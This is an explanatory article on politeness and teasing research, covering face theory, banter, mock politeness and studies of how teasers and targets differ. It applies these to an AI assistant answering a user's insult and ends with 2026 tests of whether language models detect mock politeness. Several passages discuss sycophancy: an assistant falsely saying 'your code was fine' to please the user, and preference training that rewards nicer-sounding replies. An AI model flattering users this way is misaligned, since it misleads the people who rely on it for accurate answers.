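# How far an AI assistant should join teasing, banter and rudeness from users

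## What are face, politeness and banter?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for code, essays and advice, but they also joke with them, swear at them, insult them and sometimes ask for an insult back. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether the assistant should joke back, apologise, object, or ignore the remark and continue with the task. Since the 1950s, linguists and sociologists have studied how people make the same choices with each other, mainly in research on politeness. Most of the terms for discussing what an assistant should do come from that research.

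Suppose a user is writing a program with an assistant's help. The program crashes again, and the user types, "Third crash in a row, you useless toaster." The user might type this as good-natured teasing or in fury after a wasted evening. Suppose also that the crash comes from line 40, which the user changed an hour ago without mentioning it. An honest reply then has to say that the user's own change caused the crash, which the user will not enjoy reading.

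### Face and the acts that threaten it

The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the idea of face, familiar from the phrases "losing face" and "saving face", into social science in his essay "On Face-Work" (1955), later reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). He defined face as the social value that a person claims in an encounter through the part that others take them to be playing. For example, someone who talks like an experienced programmer claims the standing of one and then has to live up to it. Face in this sense is public and temporary. Other people can support the claim or damage it, and a person whose conduct contradicts it risks embarrassment.

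The toaster remark damages the assistant's face, because face concerns its image as a competent helper rather than any feelings it may have. The user's face is at stake too. By editing code and giving orders about it, the user claims to know what they are doing, and the truth about line 40 undercuts that claim.

In *Universals in language usage* (1978), Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on Goffman's idea of face. They reissued it as a book, *Politeness* (1987), with a long new introduction. They model speakers as rational people with two standing wants. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free of imposition. They call acts that by their nature run against either want face-threatening acts. Criticism, disagreement, ridicule and insults threaten the hearer's positive face. Orders, requests, advice and reminders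 threaten the hearer's negative face because they press the hearer to do something. Speakers can also threaten their own face, as when they admit a fault by apologizing or acknowledge a debt by giving thanks.

A user who says "You useless toaster" to the assistant threatens positive face. The assistant does the same when it tells a user "your change to line 40 caused the crash", and if it adds "change it back", it also threatens negative face.

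### Five options and a formula

A speaker with something unwelcome to say has five options, in Brown and Levinson's scheme, which run from the most exposed to the safest. For the assistant with news about line 40 they might look like this:

1. Say it baldly: "Line 40 is wrong. You changed it."
2. Say it with positive politeness, which attends to the wish to be liked: "Restructuring that loop was a good idea. We just need to put line 40 back."
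3. Say it with negative politeness, which attends to the wish to be left alone: "Sorry to raise this, but could line 40 have changed since the last version?"
4. Hint at it, so that the speaker could deny having meant it: "Crashes like this often start with a renamed variable."
5. Leave it unsaid, and quietly repair line 40.

The bald statement is clear and earns the speaker credit for honesty, but it may seem tactless. It is the normal choice when time is short or when the hearer plainly benefits, as when one driver tells another that their headlights are on. It need not involve any insult. A hint earns credit for tact, but the hearer may miss it. Silence offends nobody but teaches the hearer nothing, so if the assistant silently repairs a user's line 40, the user may well make the same change tomorrow.

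Brown and Levinson propose that speakers choose among the five by estimating the weight of the threat:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers that kind of imposition. The heavier the threat, the further down the list a rational speaker will go.

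In a made-up example, each quantity runs from 1 to 5, and a programmer has to tell someone "your change broke the program", a criticism with an R of 2. If the listener is a close friend of equal standing, D and P are both 1, and W is 4. If the listener is a stranger of equal standing, D rises to 4, P stays at 1, and W is 7. The theory predicts that the friend will hear something near the top of the list and the stranger something softer. If the stranger is also a client who could cancel a contract, P might rise to 4 and W to 10, and the programmer may only hint. The theory predicts softer options as W rises, but it doesn't fix the values at which a speaker must switch from one option to the next.

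A speaker risks little by being rude when social distance (D) is small, as between friends, or when the hearer's power over the speaker (P) is small, as when a customer abuses a waiter who cannot answer back. An assistant has almost no power over its user. The user therefore risks little with the toaster remark, whether it is friendly or hostile, and the assistant can infer almost nothing from the rudeness alone about whether the user feels close to it. When the assistant speaks, D and P are both fairly high, because a new user is a stranger who can leave, complain or give the reply a bad rating. Under the formula, a speaker in that position would hedge and apologise, and one who serves strangers all day would do so with nearly everyone.

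### Jokes and white lies on the same list

Brown and Levinson list fifteen strategies of positive politeness. The eighth is to joke. Jokes rely on knowledge and values that speaker and hearer share, so making one can draw attention to what they have in common and put the hearer at ease. The fourth is to signal that both belong to the same group, for example by using slang. The sixth is to avoid disagreement through token agreement, pseudo-agreement, hedged opinions or white lies.

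So two quite different replies can fall into the same category. The assistant could write, "The toaster has found your problem: line 40 changed an hour ago." Or it could write, "You're right, my mistake, your code was fine." Both are friendly and look after the user's positive face, but only the first is true. Terkourafi (2018), in *Lying and Politeness*, separates white lies from "real" lies and argues that a white lie is polite because the speaker is willing to say something untrue. That willingness can be kind between people, but in an assistant that people consult for facts, it starts to become sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

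The joke also contains a falsehood, since the assistant is not a toaster. Unlike a white lie, which usually depends on the listener believing it, the joke fails unless the listener recognizes the falsehood. An assistant can therefore be playful without being dishonest, which is not obvious from a theory that puts jokes and white lies in the same category.

### How an insult can be friendly

Making fun of someone is harder to explain than joking with them, because it openly breaks the rules of politeness. The linguist Geoffrey Leech addresses this in *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983). He supposes that speakers ordinarily follow a Politeness Principle, with maxims such as minimizing criticism of others and disagreement with them. Other principles exploit it, including the Banter Principle, which Taylor (2015) quotes in full in *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*: to show solidarity with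 a hearer, say something that is obviously untrue and obviously impolite to that hearer.

Banter works because the remark is both impolite and plainly false. The impoliteness shows the hearer that the speaker has dropped the usual courtesies. Since the remark is plainly false, the hearer can't take it as real criticism, and infers instead that the two of them are close enough not to need courtesy. The linguist Trudgill gives a simple example in *Where does 'banter' come from?*. Someone says they have been working flat out for sixteen hours, and a friend answers, "Been taking things a bit easy today then, have you?"

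The toaster remark only partly passes this test. It is certainly impolite, and "toaster" is certainly untrue of an assistant. But after three crashes, "useless" is not obviously untrue, and the user may mean it. If the program had run perfectly the first time, the same "you useless toaster" would easily meet both conditions. Whether the remark passes therefore depends on how well the program ran, which the words alone don't show.

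Culpeper (1996), in *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness*, uses the term mock impoliteness for insults that are impolite only on the surface, because the people involved do not take them as meant to offend. The standard example is banter, in which both sides trade such insults. The wording alone does not settle whether an insult is mock impoliteness. Culpeper and van Dorst searched a large collection of English for impolite formulas and found that insulting forms of address were among those most strongly associated with hostile settings. "You useless toaster" is an insult of this form. Swear words did not seem to strengthen the association, although Culpeper and van Dorst describe their evidence for this as weak. If they are right, an assistant would be mistaken to treat every swear word as a sign of anger.

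A recorded conversation helps show why rudeness can signal closeness. *Impoliteness and Conversational Joking* (Kotthoff, 1996) draws on recordings of twenty informal gatherings in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. At one of them, in Vienna in 1995, a group of old friends noticed that their hostess, Lilo, had served a cheap wine and left the price sticker on the bottle. When asked whether she had bought it, Lilo said she had stolen it. One guest suggested that she could have added a "1" to the price. Later Lilo mentioned that her friend Elisa had drunk the same wine before and had not phoned the next day to complain. Another guest said Elisa had not been able to phone. When Lilo answered one of the early jibes seriously, two guests quickly came to her defence.

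Kotthoff argues that the guests were showing how little their friendship depended on good manners. On this account, friends who mock a hostess's wine and stay friends signal that their relationship is secure, because the same insult from a stranger would put the acquaintance at risk. Most of Kotthoff's recordings come from circles of postgraduate academics, so they provide little evidence of how common such talk is elsewhere, but the mechanism does not depend on the speakers being academics.

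The wine example also shows a gap in Leech's first condition. The wine really was cheap, and Lilo really had left the sticker on. The guests were exaggerating a true and slightly embarrassing fact. Taylor notes that other researchers have described banter as a way of telling the truth playfully, so that the speaker can say afterwards that it was only a joke. A user who types "useless toaster" may be doing the same, using "toaster" affectionately but sincerely finding the assistant useless.

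Rudeness that signals affection between old friends is also harder to interpret with an assistant, because there may be no relationship behind it. Trudgill describes a closer case. Since people can safely be rude only to those they like, a speaker may be rude to a near-stranger to show liking, as if they were already friends. Trudgill finds that this generally works in Britain and Ireland but warns that it often fails elsewhere, including in parts of the United States, where listeners may hear plain rudeness even when the speaker is smiling, a cue that text lacks.

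Mock politeness is the reverse case, in which the speaker uses polite words to wound. After the third crash, the user might have typed, "Marvellous work, thank you so much." Leech treats such irony as a friendly-looking way of giving offence. *Notes from Geoffrey Leech's Principles of Pragmatics* (García Landa, 2021) records his description of banter as "an offensive way of being friendly". Irony gives the attacker a practical advantage because the target finds it awkward to reply rudely to courteous words, whereas an open insult invites another because people tend to return rudeness in kind.

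Culpeper's definition of mock politeness requires that the politeness be "obviously insincere". Unlike a liar, a sarcastic speaker wants the hearer to notice the mismatch between words and meaning. Taylor studied some 96 million words from two online forums, one British and one Italian, to see what ordinary people call this behaviour. The behaviour was more varied than the theories had suggested, and sarcasm was only one part of it. People's choice of label depended partly on whether they were the target or an onlooker, and on the speaker's gender.

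All of these definitions depend on the pretence being obvious. Taylor points out that an outside analyst has no good way to measure how obvious it was to the people involved, and has to look at how they reacted. An assistant is in a slightly better position because it is part of the conversation and can see what the user types next. When it has to interpret the toaster message, though, it has only the words and whatever came before them.

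### Objections to Brown and Levinson

Brown and Levinson's book remains the usual starting point for research on politeness, though it has always had critics. One dispute is over its claim to describe all human societies. Brown and Levinson studied three unrelated languages in detail, Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mayan communities in Mexico, and English, and argued that the similarities among them reflect principles common to all people. *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, by Lim, collects the replies from scholars of other languages. Anna Wierzbicka observed that "Would you like to have dinner tonight?" is an invitation in English, but that a Polish speaker would hear the equivalent as a genuine question. LuMing Mao argued that Chinese has two notions of face, *mianzi* (prestige) and *lian* (the respect a group gives to someone of good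 character). Both depend on the community's judgement, and in Mao's view neither matches Brown and Levinson's negative face, which is a private wish to be left alone.

Lim defends the theory, arguing that a person with much *mianzi* has a stronger claim not to be imposed upon, so prestige is a form of negative face after all. Lim also cites Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-nam Yang, who tested the theory on Korean and American respondents and confirmed most of its predictions, with some irregularities. Both groups judged a request more polite when its wording asked less of the hearer. The theory also allows for cultural difference, since D, P and R can take different values in different societies. But if negative face includes prestige, and the three quantities can take whatever values a culture requires, the theory can describe almost any society's manners after the fact and therefore predicts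 less. For an assistant with users in every country, it is safer to conclude only that people everywhere seem to care about their standing with others, and that what damages it varies.

A second line of criticism holds that Brown and Levinson judged sentences one at a time. Douglas Glick complained in 1996 that they relied on examples without saying who was speaking or in what circumstances, and treated utterances as threatening in themselves. Lim answers that they made this claim only about certain kinds of act, such as criticism, but concedes that many of their examples lack context. Kotthoff raises a more basic objection, that the formula treats distance and power as settled before anyone speaks, although people change both by talking. The guests in Vienna confirmed their closeness by mocking the wine. A user who calls an assistant a toaster may be trying to start a joking relationship,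 in which case the distance, D, is partly a result of the remark and cannot be used to predict it.

Brown and Levinson's theory partly allows for this. They describe speakers who choose an unexpected strategy to redefine how distant or powerful the other person is, and they mention joking as a way to make a request seem smaller than it is. Kotthoff accepts that they never aimed to study whole conversations, but she rejects their treatment of jokes as a kind of politeness. If slang, nicknames and mockery all count as polite, the word no longer separates courtesy from the other ways people look after a relationship. Nobody at Lilo's table would have called the remarks about her wine polite. Kotthoff's objection seems right, and it matters for assistants because being courteous and being friendly are different aims, and a system can manage one while failing at the other.

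The third complaint is that the theory neglected deliberate rudeness. Culpeper noted in 1996 that theorists had concentrated on how people maintain harmony and had done little work on how they attack one another. He proposed a framework for impoliteness that mirrors Brown and Levinson's, with strategies for damaging face instead of protecting it. Brown and Levinson do briefly discuss how a speaker can insult someone by being less polite than the situation calls for. The field has since moved closer to the critics' views. *Politeness and impoliteness*, a review of some forty years of work in linguistics and neighbouring disciplines, describes a shift towards studying both as things that people negotiate within a conversation and a culture, with more attention to open conflict.

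### How an assistant gets its tone

An assistant's manner comes from training and written instructions, and developers do not usually program D, P and R into it. They first train a language model to predict text across an enormous body of human writing, which includes courteous letters, forum quarrels and friends insulting each other, so at this stage the model can continue a conversation in almost any tone. They then train it on sample conversations that show the manner they want, and on comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two replies and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. If the judges tend to prefer warm and apologetic answers, the assistant will become warmer and more apologetic, even if nobody at the company chose that as a policy. Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave and use them in training. A company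 that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's first message and that might ask for the voice of a bank clerk or a rude pirate. Users can also ask for a different manner. When neither the company nor the user has asked for one, the assistant uses its default manner, and this is how it would answer the toaster remark in most conversations.

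## When does teasing between people bond, and when does it hurt?

Some researchers treat teasing as a kind of bullying, while others describe playful banter that brings people closer, as Andrews (2024) notes in *Is teasing meant to be mean or nice*. *Just kidding*, a 2020 review of the evolutionary roots of playful teasing, allows for both views because it treats a tease as a mixture of aggression and play. A mostly aggressive tease may sound hostile to the target and can do lasting damage to the relationship, while a mostly playful one may be enjoyable for both people and bring them closer.

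Podnar's *Friendly Antagonism in Humorous Interactions* calls friendly teasing "prosocial teasing". A friend says "You're an idiot", the words clash with what both people know about the friendship, and the target hears something like "I accept you". When a stranger says it, there is no friendship for the words to clash with. Leech's Banter Principle is similar but requires the insult to be obviously untrue, whereas in Podnar's account it only has to clash with the relationship. Someone who has just locked their keys in the car can enjoy being called an idiot by a friend, even though the charge is hard to deny.

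### Two views of the same tease

*Intentions in Teasing* (Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, 2006) provides the most detailed evidence on how teasing goes wrong. Its first study involved 35 pairs of college roommates, with one member of each pair as the teaser and the other as the target. The teaser described in writing a time they had teased the target, and the target read the description. Each then privately rated how humorous, light-hearted, mean, hurtful and annoying the tease had been. Teasers rated the teasing more favourably than targets did, averaging 7.77 compared with 6.82 on a combined scale from 1 to 11.

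Kruger and colleagues tested whether teasers rate teases more favourably simply because they remember their funnier efforts. They asked 35 couples to rate four teases each, two that the man recalled and two that the woman recalled, with each partner as the teaser in half of them. Teasers still gave higher ratings than targets, regardless of who had recalled the tease, although the gap was only about a quarter of a point when men teased women and just over half a point when women teased men. In a third study, 87 students recalled either teasing a friend or relative or being teased. Ratings averaged 8.49 for teasers and 6.53 for targets, but this wider gap is less reliable because the two groups were describing different teases.

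Kruger and colleagues showed that teasers and targets disagree about how harsh the tease was. Earlier research had already found that people feel worse about being teased than about teasing, but that could be true even if both sides agreed about what happened. Someone who takes a punch on the arm feels worse than the person who threw it, even if both agree on how hard it was.

The targets' average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 6 in all three studies. The typical target among these roommates, couples, friends and relatives found the tease more friendly than nasty, though less friendly than the teaser believed, so these results don't show that most teasing hurts.

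### Why the target sees less of the joke

Because teasers know what they mean, they tend to assume that the listener does too. Kruger and colleagues compare this to people moving a sofa through a narrow hallway, who shout "Angle it!" at each other, each sure that the instruction makes sense. Teasers usually add a smile or a playful tone of voice to show that they don't mean the remark, but people often misread such signals. The target therefore sees the negative remark more clearly than the playful intent behind it.

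Even a target who knows that the teaser meant well may not give them much credit for it. People tend to judge themselves by their intentions and others by their actions. In an earlier experiment that Kruger and colleagues describe, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water to earn money for charity. They judged their own altruism largely by how long they had meant to hold out, while observers judged it by how long they actually did. Teasing followed the same pattern in the study of friends and relatives, where teasers rated the importance of the fact that they were only kidding at 9.31 out of 11, and targets rated it at 6.31.

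Telling people that a tease was only a joke seems to help, but not by much. Kruger and colleagues tested whether an explanation would close the gap between teasers and targets, as it should if targets only lacked information. They asked 315 students to write down something they had said to tease someone, and some of the students also explained what they had meant by it. Another 315 students then read the descriptions. Without an explanation, the teasers' ratings were one point higher than the readers' (7.61 against 6.61). With one, the difference was 0.73, about a quarter smaller, and this reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The readers were also outsiders with no feelings at stake.

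In the last study, 171 students came to the laboratory in groups of three and answered getting-to-know-you questions together. One of them then wrote a teasing description of another. The experimenters told some writers to give a playful ribbing, as they might to someone they liked, and others to "bring the person down a peg". Targets of the hostile descriptions thought them kinder than the writers did, rating them 1.81 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with the writers' 1.39.

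Targets rated the hostile teases less harshly than the writers did, which suggests that they couldn't see the writer's intention, good or bad, rather than that they were simply touchy. The third student in each group, who had no part in the tease, gave ratings that did not differ significantly from the target's. A target who misses the affection in a tease is therefore not necessarily oversensitive, because a neutral reader may miss it too.

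The friendly descriptions did not do especially well either. Writers rated them at 2.56 and targets at 2.45, a negligible difference, with both ratings near the middle of the scale. Several writers said they felt uncomfortable making fun of someone they barely knew. The earlier studies used a different scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, of the five studies, this one comes closest to an assistant's situation, because the people had only just met and the teasing was written.

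These results apply to an assistant and its user in both directions. A user who affectionately types "you useless toaster" will probably overestimate how obvious the affection is. If an assistant teases a user, the user may well miss some of the joke.

### Sore subjects

Kruger and colleagues also asked whether the subject of a tease mattered. Two coders sorted the teases from the study of friends and relatives by topic, and the gap between teasers and targets varied a great deal:

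| Subject of the tease | Teasers' rating | Targets' rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 8.78 | 5.59 | 3.19 |
| Relationships or sex | 8.77 | 6.00 | 2.77 |
| Behaviour | 7.90 | 7.21 | 0.69 |
| Other | 8.27 | 7.07 | 1.20 |

One participant described teasing a girlfriend about her weight despite knowing that she was self-conscious about it. Another had teased a sister for spelling DNA "denay". Teasers rated teases about appearance slightly higher than teases about behaviour, while targets of teases about appearance gave the only average rating below the midpoint. Each average comes from 5 to 15 people, and Kruger and colleagues warn that they had not planned the comparison in advance. But the pattern is plausible, because someone's body matters more to them than a spelling mistake and is harder to change.

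What counts as trivial depends on the person. The joke about "denay" would feel very different to a sister who had struggled for years with dyslexia. An experienced programmer might laugh about an error on line 40, but a beginner who already suspects they are bad at programming might not.

The coders also rated how mean each tease was. Targets rated meaner teases worse, but teasers rated them better. Both correlations were modest (−0.32 and 0.35), and Kruger and colleagues say the finding needs repeating. Teasers may have rated meaner teases better because people save their harshest jokes for those they feel closest to. If the result holds up, teasers are especially bad at judging how a joke was received when the joke was cruel.

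### Closeness and power

Gorman (2008), in *Minimizing a Potential Threat*, found that participants viewed teasing negatively in general but considerably more positively in close relationships. In a second study, participants randomly assigned to think about someone close to them viewed teasing more favourably than those assigned to think about someone they were not close to. Gorman's explanation is that closeness motivates people to take a tease well. On this view, friends understand each other's jokes better and also want them to be friendly, while strangers have less reason to take a joke that way.

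Between close friends, the gap that Kruger and colleagues found may almost disappear. In *The Role of a Bystander in Targets' Perceptions of Teasing Among Friends*, Kim and Palomares (2022) had 212 pairs of friends play two rounds of *Where's Waldo*, a puzzle about finding a small figure in a crowded picture. They secretly gave one friend the answers and asked that friend to tease the other after each round, in whatever way came naturally. On a seven-point scale, teasers rated their wish to be playful at 5.75 and their wish to provoke at 3.48. The targets, who didn't know about the instruction, estimated 5.70 and 3.05, so on average they saw about as much playfulness as their friends intended and somewhat less provocation.

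This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but the conditions were close to ideal. The friends were sitting next to each other, and the teasing was about losing a children's puzzle. Averages can also hide pairs in which one friend badly misread the other. Even so, the result suggests that the gap between teaser and target depends on the circumstances.

Power affects who can safely tease whom. In *Teasing in hierarchical and intimate relations*, Keltner, Young, Heerey and colleagues (1998) gave members of an American college fraternity and romantic couples pairs of initials and asked them to make up nicknames for one another, with a story to justify each. Low-status fraternity members teased more gently than high-status ones, with less threat to the target's face and more signals that they were joking. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts this, since mocking a senior member is riskier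 than mocking a junior one, who may not feel free to reply. So a harsh tease may reflect how much the teaser can get away with rather than how fond they are of the target.

Couples who were more satisfied with their relationship also teased more gently. This qualifies Kotthoff's argument, from the dinner in Vienna, that friends show how secure they are by being rude. People in a secure relationship may be able to mock each other safely, but they don't necessarily do it more harshly.

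Being able to answer back also matters, because it turns one-sided mockery into banter and gives the target some control over where it goes. Lilo, the hostess in Vienna, could answer her guests jokingly or seriously. A new employee whose manager teases them in a meeting may not be able to do either, because joking back could seem insolent and a serious answer humourless.

### Onlookers and polite laughter

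An audience can change how a tease feels. Kim and Palomares left some pairs of friends alone and put others in a room with a stranger who pretended to be marking students' papers. The stranger either laughed moderately at the teasing or kept marking in silence. A laugh might show the target that an outsider also sees the tease as play, whereas silence leaves the target with a witness to the insult and no sign that anyone found it funny. Kim and Palomares therefore predicted that provocative teasing would hurt most in front of a silent stranger. They found that the link between the teaser's aims and the target's reaction depended on whether a stranger was there and how the stranger behaved.

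The target's laughter is harder to interpret. People tend to laugh at teasing they find playful, so a laugh is some evidence that a tease went well. But a hurt target also has good reasons to laugh. Laughing ends an awkward moment quickly, while objecting means criticizing the teaser, which is itself a face-threatening act. The teaser can also reply that it was only a joke, and the objection may suggest that the tease touched on something true. Objecting is riskier still when the teaser is the target's boss, or when other people are watching and laughing.

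Kruger and colleagues point out that targets may want to deny that a tease was cruel, so they separated the roommates before asking for ratings and promised that neither would see the other's answers. Someone laughing in front of the teaser has no such privacy. Adding to the joke or starting the next round is stronger evidence that the target is enjoying it. A short laugh followed by a change of subject is hard to interpret. Someone who welcomes a joke about their spelling also has not agreed to jokes about more sensitive subjects, such as their marriage.

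### Culture, gender and temperament

How people take a tease also depends partly on where and how they grew up. In *Culture and Teasing*, Campos, Keltner, Beck and colleagues (2007) reasoned that a tease lowers the target's standing a little but benefits the relationship, so people should mind it less if their culture puts less emphasis on standing out favourably from others. In four studies, Asian Americans attributed friendlier intentions to teasers than European Americans did, and enjoyed being teased more. Differences in personality or in the teasers' behaviour did not account for this. Campos and colleagues suggest that being teased as children may better prepare Asian Americans to overlook the slight and appreciate the friendliness. Both groups lived in the United States, so the studies do not show how people in Asia and Europe would differ.

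Speakers of the same language can also differ in how they take teasing. The linguist Haugh describes jocular mockery, in which people playfully make fun of each other, as a recognizable and recurrent practice in everyday talk among Anglo-Australians. Trudgill's warning about parts of the United States suggests that the practice would not work everywhere. An assistant therefore can't predict much about how a user will take an insult just from the fact that they write in English.

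Gender seems to be an even poorer guide. In the study of friends and relatives, the gap between teasers and targets was about three points among men and one point among women. But Kruger and colleagues found no such difference among 630 students, a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting one.

Individual temperament may matter more. *Interpreting Teasing Through Texting* (Keane, 2022) found that people who scored higher on rejection sensitivity, a tendency to expect rejection and react strongly to it, read teasing text messages more negatively. A teaser usually cannot see this trait, especially in someone they have just met.

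### What text removes

In person, people hear a tease and see the speaker's face and posture. *Introducing RISC* (Rothermich and Pell, 2015) presents a set of short videos for testing how well people combine these cues. In the videos, two people speak sincerely, joke, use sarcasm or tell white lies. Their relationship also varies, because a line that is plainly a joke between partners might not be one between a boss and an employee.

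Teasing is difficult to recognize even when people can hear the speaker. In *Perception of speaker sincerity in complex social interactions by cochlear implant users*, participants identified sincere remarks better than sarcasm or teasing, and they did worst on teasing. The difference was larger when they had no verbal context. One explanation is a "truth bias", meaning that listeners assume people mean what they say unless something suggests otherwise. This bias leads them to take a teasing insult at face value.

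Writing removes the sound of the voice, and writers tend to underestimate how much harder this makes their tone to recognize. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments by Justin Kruger and colleagues. In one, students sent each other serious and sarcastic statements, either by email or in a voice recording. Senders expected their partners to recognize the tone about 78 per cent of the time with either method. Listeners recognized it about 73 per cent of the time, but email readers did so only about 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given them 50. Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism. A writer who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm in the sentence and finds it hard to imagine reading the same words without it.

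People who text use substitutes for tone of voice, and some work better than others. Keane showed participants teasing messages in three versions: plain, with "lol", and with a winking emoji with its tongue out. Participants interpreted the emoji version more positively than the other two. Perhaps people type "lol" so often that readers have stopped noticing it. The emoji also seemed to protect the readers most sensitive to rejection, who read those messages no more negatively than other people did. In a second study, participants rated teasing messages from close friends more positively than those from acquaintances, so the relationship still matters in text.

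Keane's participants judged messages that the researchers had prepared, whereas a real message from a friend comes with a shared history. An emoji can make a friendly intention easier to see, but it cannot do much about the content of a tease, such as a joke about someone's weight. In the study of explanations by Kruger and colleagues, most of the gap remained even after readers learned what the teaser had meant. A winking face after "you useless toaster" would at least give the assistant a reason to think that the user was playing.

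## Can a language model tell banter from hostility?

To judge whether "you useless toaster" is a joke, it helps to know what the words usually mean, what relationship the two parties have, what has just happened and what the speaker wants. Friends at a dinner table know all of this, but an assistant often has only one typed line and perhaps a crash report.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) makes a similar point about the automatic filters that websites use to find abuse. These filters score each piece of text in isolation, although the same words can be abuse, affection or a quotation, depending on who says them to whom, where and when. A language model can read the earlier conversation as well. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether models can use such context to recognize mock politeness, the use of courteous words to hurt someone.

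### Insults at the emperor's court

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Chinese test of mock politeness. Its scenes come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a television drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one, a consort congratulates a rival on being blessed enough to conceive within a few days. Everyone in the hall knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment suggests that the child may not be his. The Empress catches the insult, but a less astute consort takes it as sincere praise.

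Kang and colleagues based the correct answers on 47 hours of video commentary by an analyst who goes through the drama line by line. They wrote 1,592 questions of four kinds. After reading a scene, a model has to choose what the speaker really meant, choose what a particular listener privately concluded, classify the line as polite, mock polite or openly rude, or describe each listener's reaction in its own words. Kang and colleagues also tested a small model on the multiple-choice questions without the scene, and rewrote or discarded those it could still answer.

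The strongest models are good at spotting the insult. On the public part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash each classified 89.6 per cent of the lines correctly. Describing the listeners' reactions was harder, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 58.4 out of 100. It also led across all four kinds of question, with 73.5. A model can therefore recognize a barbed compliment and still misjudge who in the room noticed it. An assistant that teases a user needs to be good at judging reactions too, because it has to predict how the user will take the joke.

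Kang and colleagues tested three models on 216 multiple-choice questions from episodes they had not used for training. The models were Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers); the same model after special training; and Gemma-4-31B, which is about four times as large. Random guessing would score about 27 per cent.

| What the prompt contained | Small model | Small model after training | Larger model |
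|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 44.0% | 52.8% | 62.0% |
| Full scene | 40.7% | 59.3% | 65.7% |
| Full scene and a definition of mock politeness | 29.2% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Full scene and expert commentary | 60.6% | 75.5% | 85.2% |

The larger model scored 85.2 per cent with commentary that gave it the expert's reading of the line, including what the speaker meant and what the listeners understood. The score therefore shows that the model can use an explanation it is given, not that it can interpret the line unaided. A user who adds "kidding, you've been great" after the toaster remark gives an assistant similar help.

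### Why a definition made things worse

The definition lowered all three scores, by between 4.6 and 15.8 points. Kang and colleagues do not give a cause, but the definition's wording may explain the drop. It describes polite remarks that are really meant to attack or manipulate, and listeners who usually understand the attack but cannot expose it. This doesn't help a model work out what a particular consort meant by a particular remark, and 174 of the 216 questions are about a speaker's meaning or a listener's conclusion. The description of listeners is also wrong for the consort who took the congratulation as sincere. A model that has just read about veiled attacks may also misread kind remarks as attacks.

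Eight months earlier, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) had concluded in *The Mask of Civility* that definitions help. They asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. With only basic instructions, the models got between 72 and 86 per cent right. A closer look at one of them, Moonshot's Kimi, showed that it consistently recognized open rudeness but sometimes mistook mock politeness for sincere politeness.

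The figures only partly support the conclusion about definitions. Definitions alone improved three models, made two slightly worse and left one unchanged. Definitions with an example of each category improved five models and left the sixth unchanged. However, there were only 100 dialogues, so a three-point change amounts to three dialogues.

The two studies' results may differ because they set models different tasks. Zhang and colleagues defined all three categories and asked models to apply them, so the definitions explained the task. Most of Kang and colleagues' questions required models to work out what a character was trying to do, which they couldn't learn from the definition of a category.

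One of the dialogues also shows how much the right label can depend on the relationship. Someone arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and blames the traffic, and a companion replies that it is a great honour for the restaurant to receive such a busy man. Zhang and colleagues count this as mock politeness, a kind of rudeness, but among old friends it would be ordinary banter. A language model wrote the dialogue, so no real person can confirm how the remark was taken.

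### What training taught the small model

Kang and colleagues turned 338 of the expert's readings into worked answers. Each one sets out the evidence in the scene, the mismatch between feeling and wording, what each listener understood and what the speaker intended, before giving the answer. They first trained the small model to imitate these worked answers. The model then answered each training question six times, and further training reinforced the answers that scored best. Answers earned points for the right choice and for correctly labelling the mismatch and the listeners' understanding.

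The model then tried each question another sixteen times. It normally got some of the questions wrong but answered them correctly more often than guessing would explain, which suggested that it was close to solving them. Kang and colleagues gave it extra copies of the worked answers to those questions and repeated the cycle. The trained model scored 59.3 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 74.5 per cent when the prompt asked it to answer in the same steps as in training.

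The content of the expert's readings mattered. In the imitation stage, the real worked answers raised the score by 25.5 points, while answers with shuffled content raised it by only 2.8. But the improvement was fairly narrow. The trained model scored 27.4 when it had to describe listeners' reactions in its own words, barely above the untrained model's 26.9. Its score rose from 42.8 to 47.7 out of 100 on a separate Chinese sarcasm test, and from 82 to 86 per cent on a test of picking the sarcastic sentence from an English pair.

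Some larger models may also have relied on what they already knew about the characters. Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 questions and kept the dialogue and relationships the same. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9 to 58.2 per cent, while the trained small model's score stayed about the same. An assistant talking to a new user has no such prior knowledge of them.

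### Politeness of the wrong kind

Models can misjudge tone in what they write as well as in what they read. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models the same short situations. In one, someone who has just given a presentation asks for an opinion. The person answering privately rates it from zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind or both.

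In the first experiment, the speaker chose from eight phrases, such as "It wasn't terrible." GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with people's (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Models matched people less well when the speaker wanted only to be informative. In that case, people often said that a poor performance "was bad", while models sometimes still softened the verdict.

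In the second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies. People hedged less when the work was good, but the models kept hedging and sounding distant. Brown and Levinson call this negative politeness, whereas people preferred positive politeness. Human judges still chose the models' replies in 66 per cent of comparisons. Zhao and Hawkins found little in the wording to explain this and suspect the judges picked whichever reply sounded nicer. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may write differently. Still, a reply can please a judge without suiting the occasion, which matters when developers train models on such judgements.

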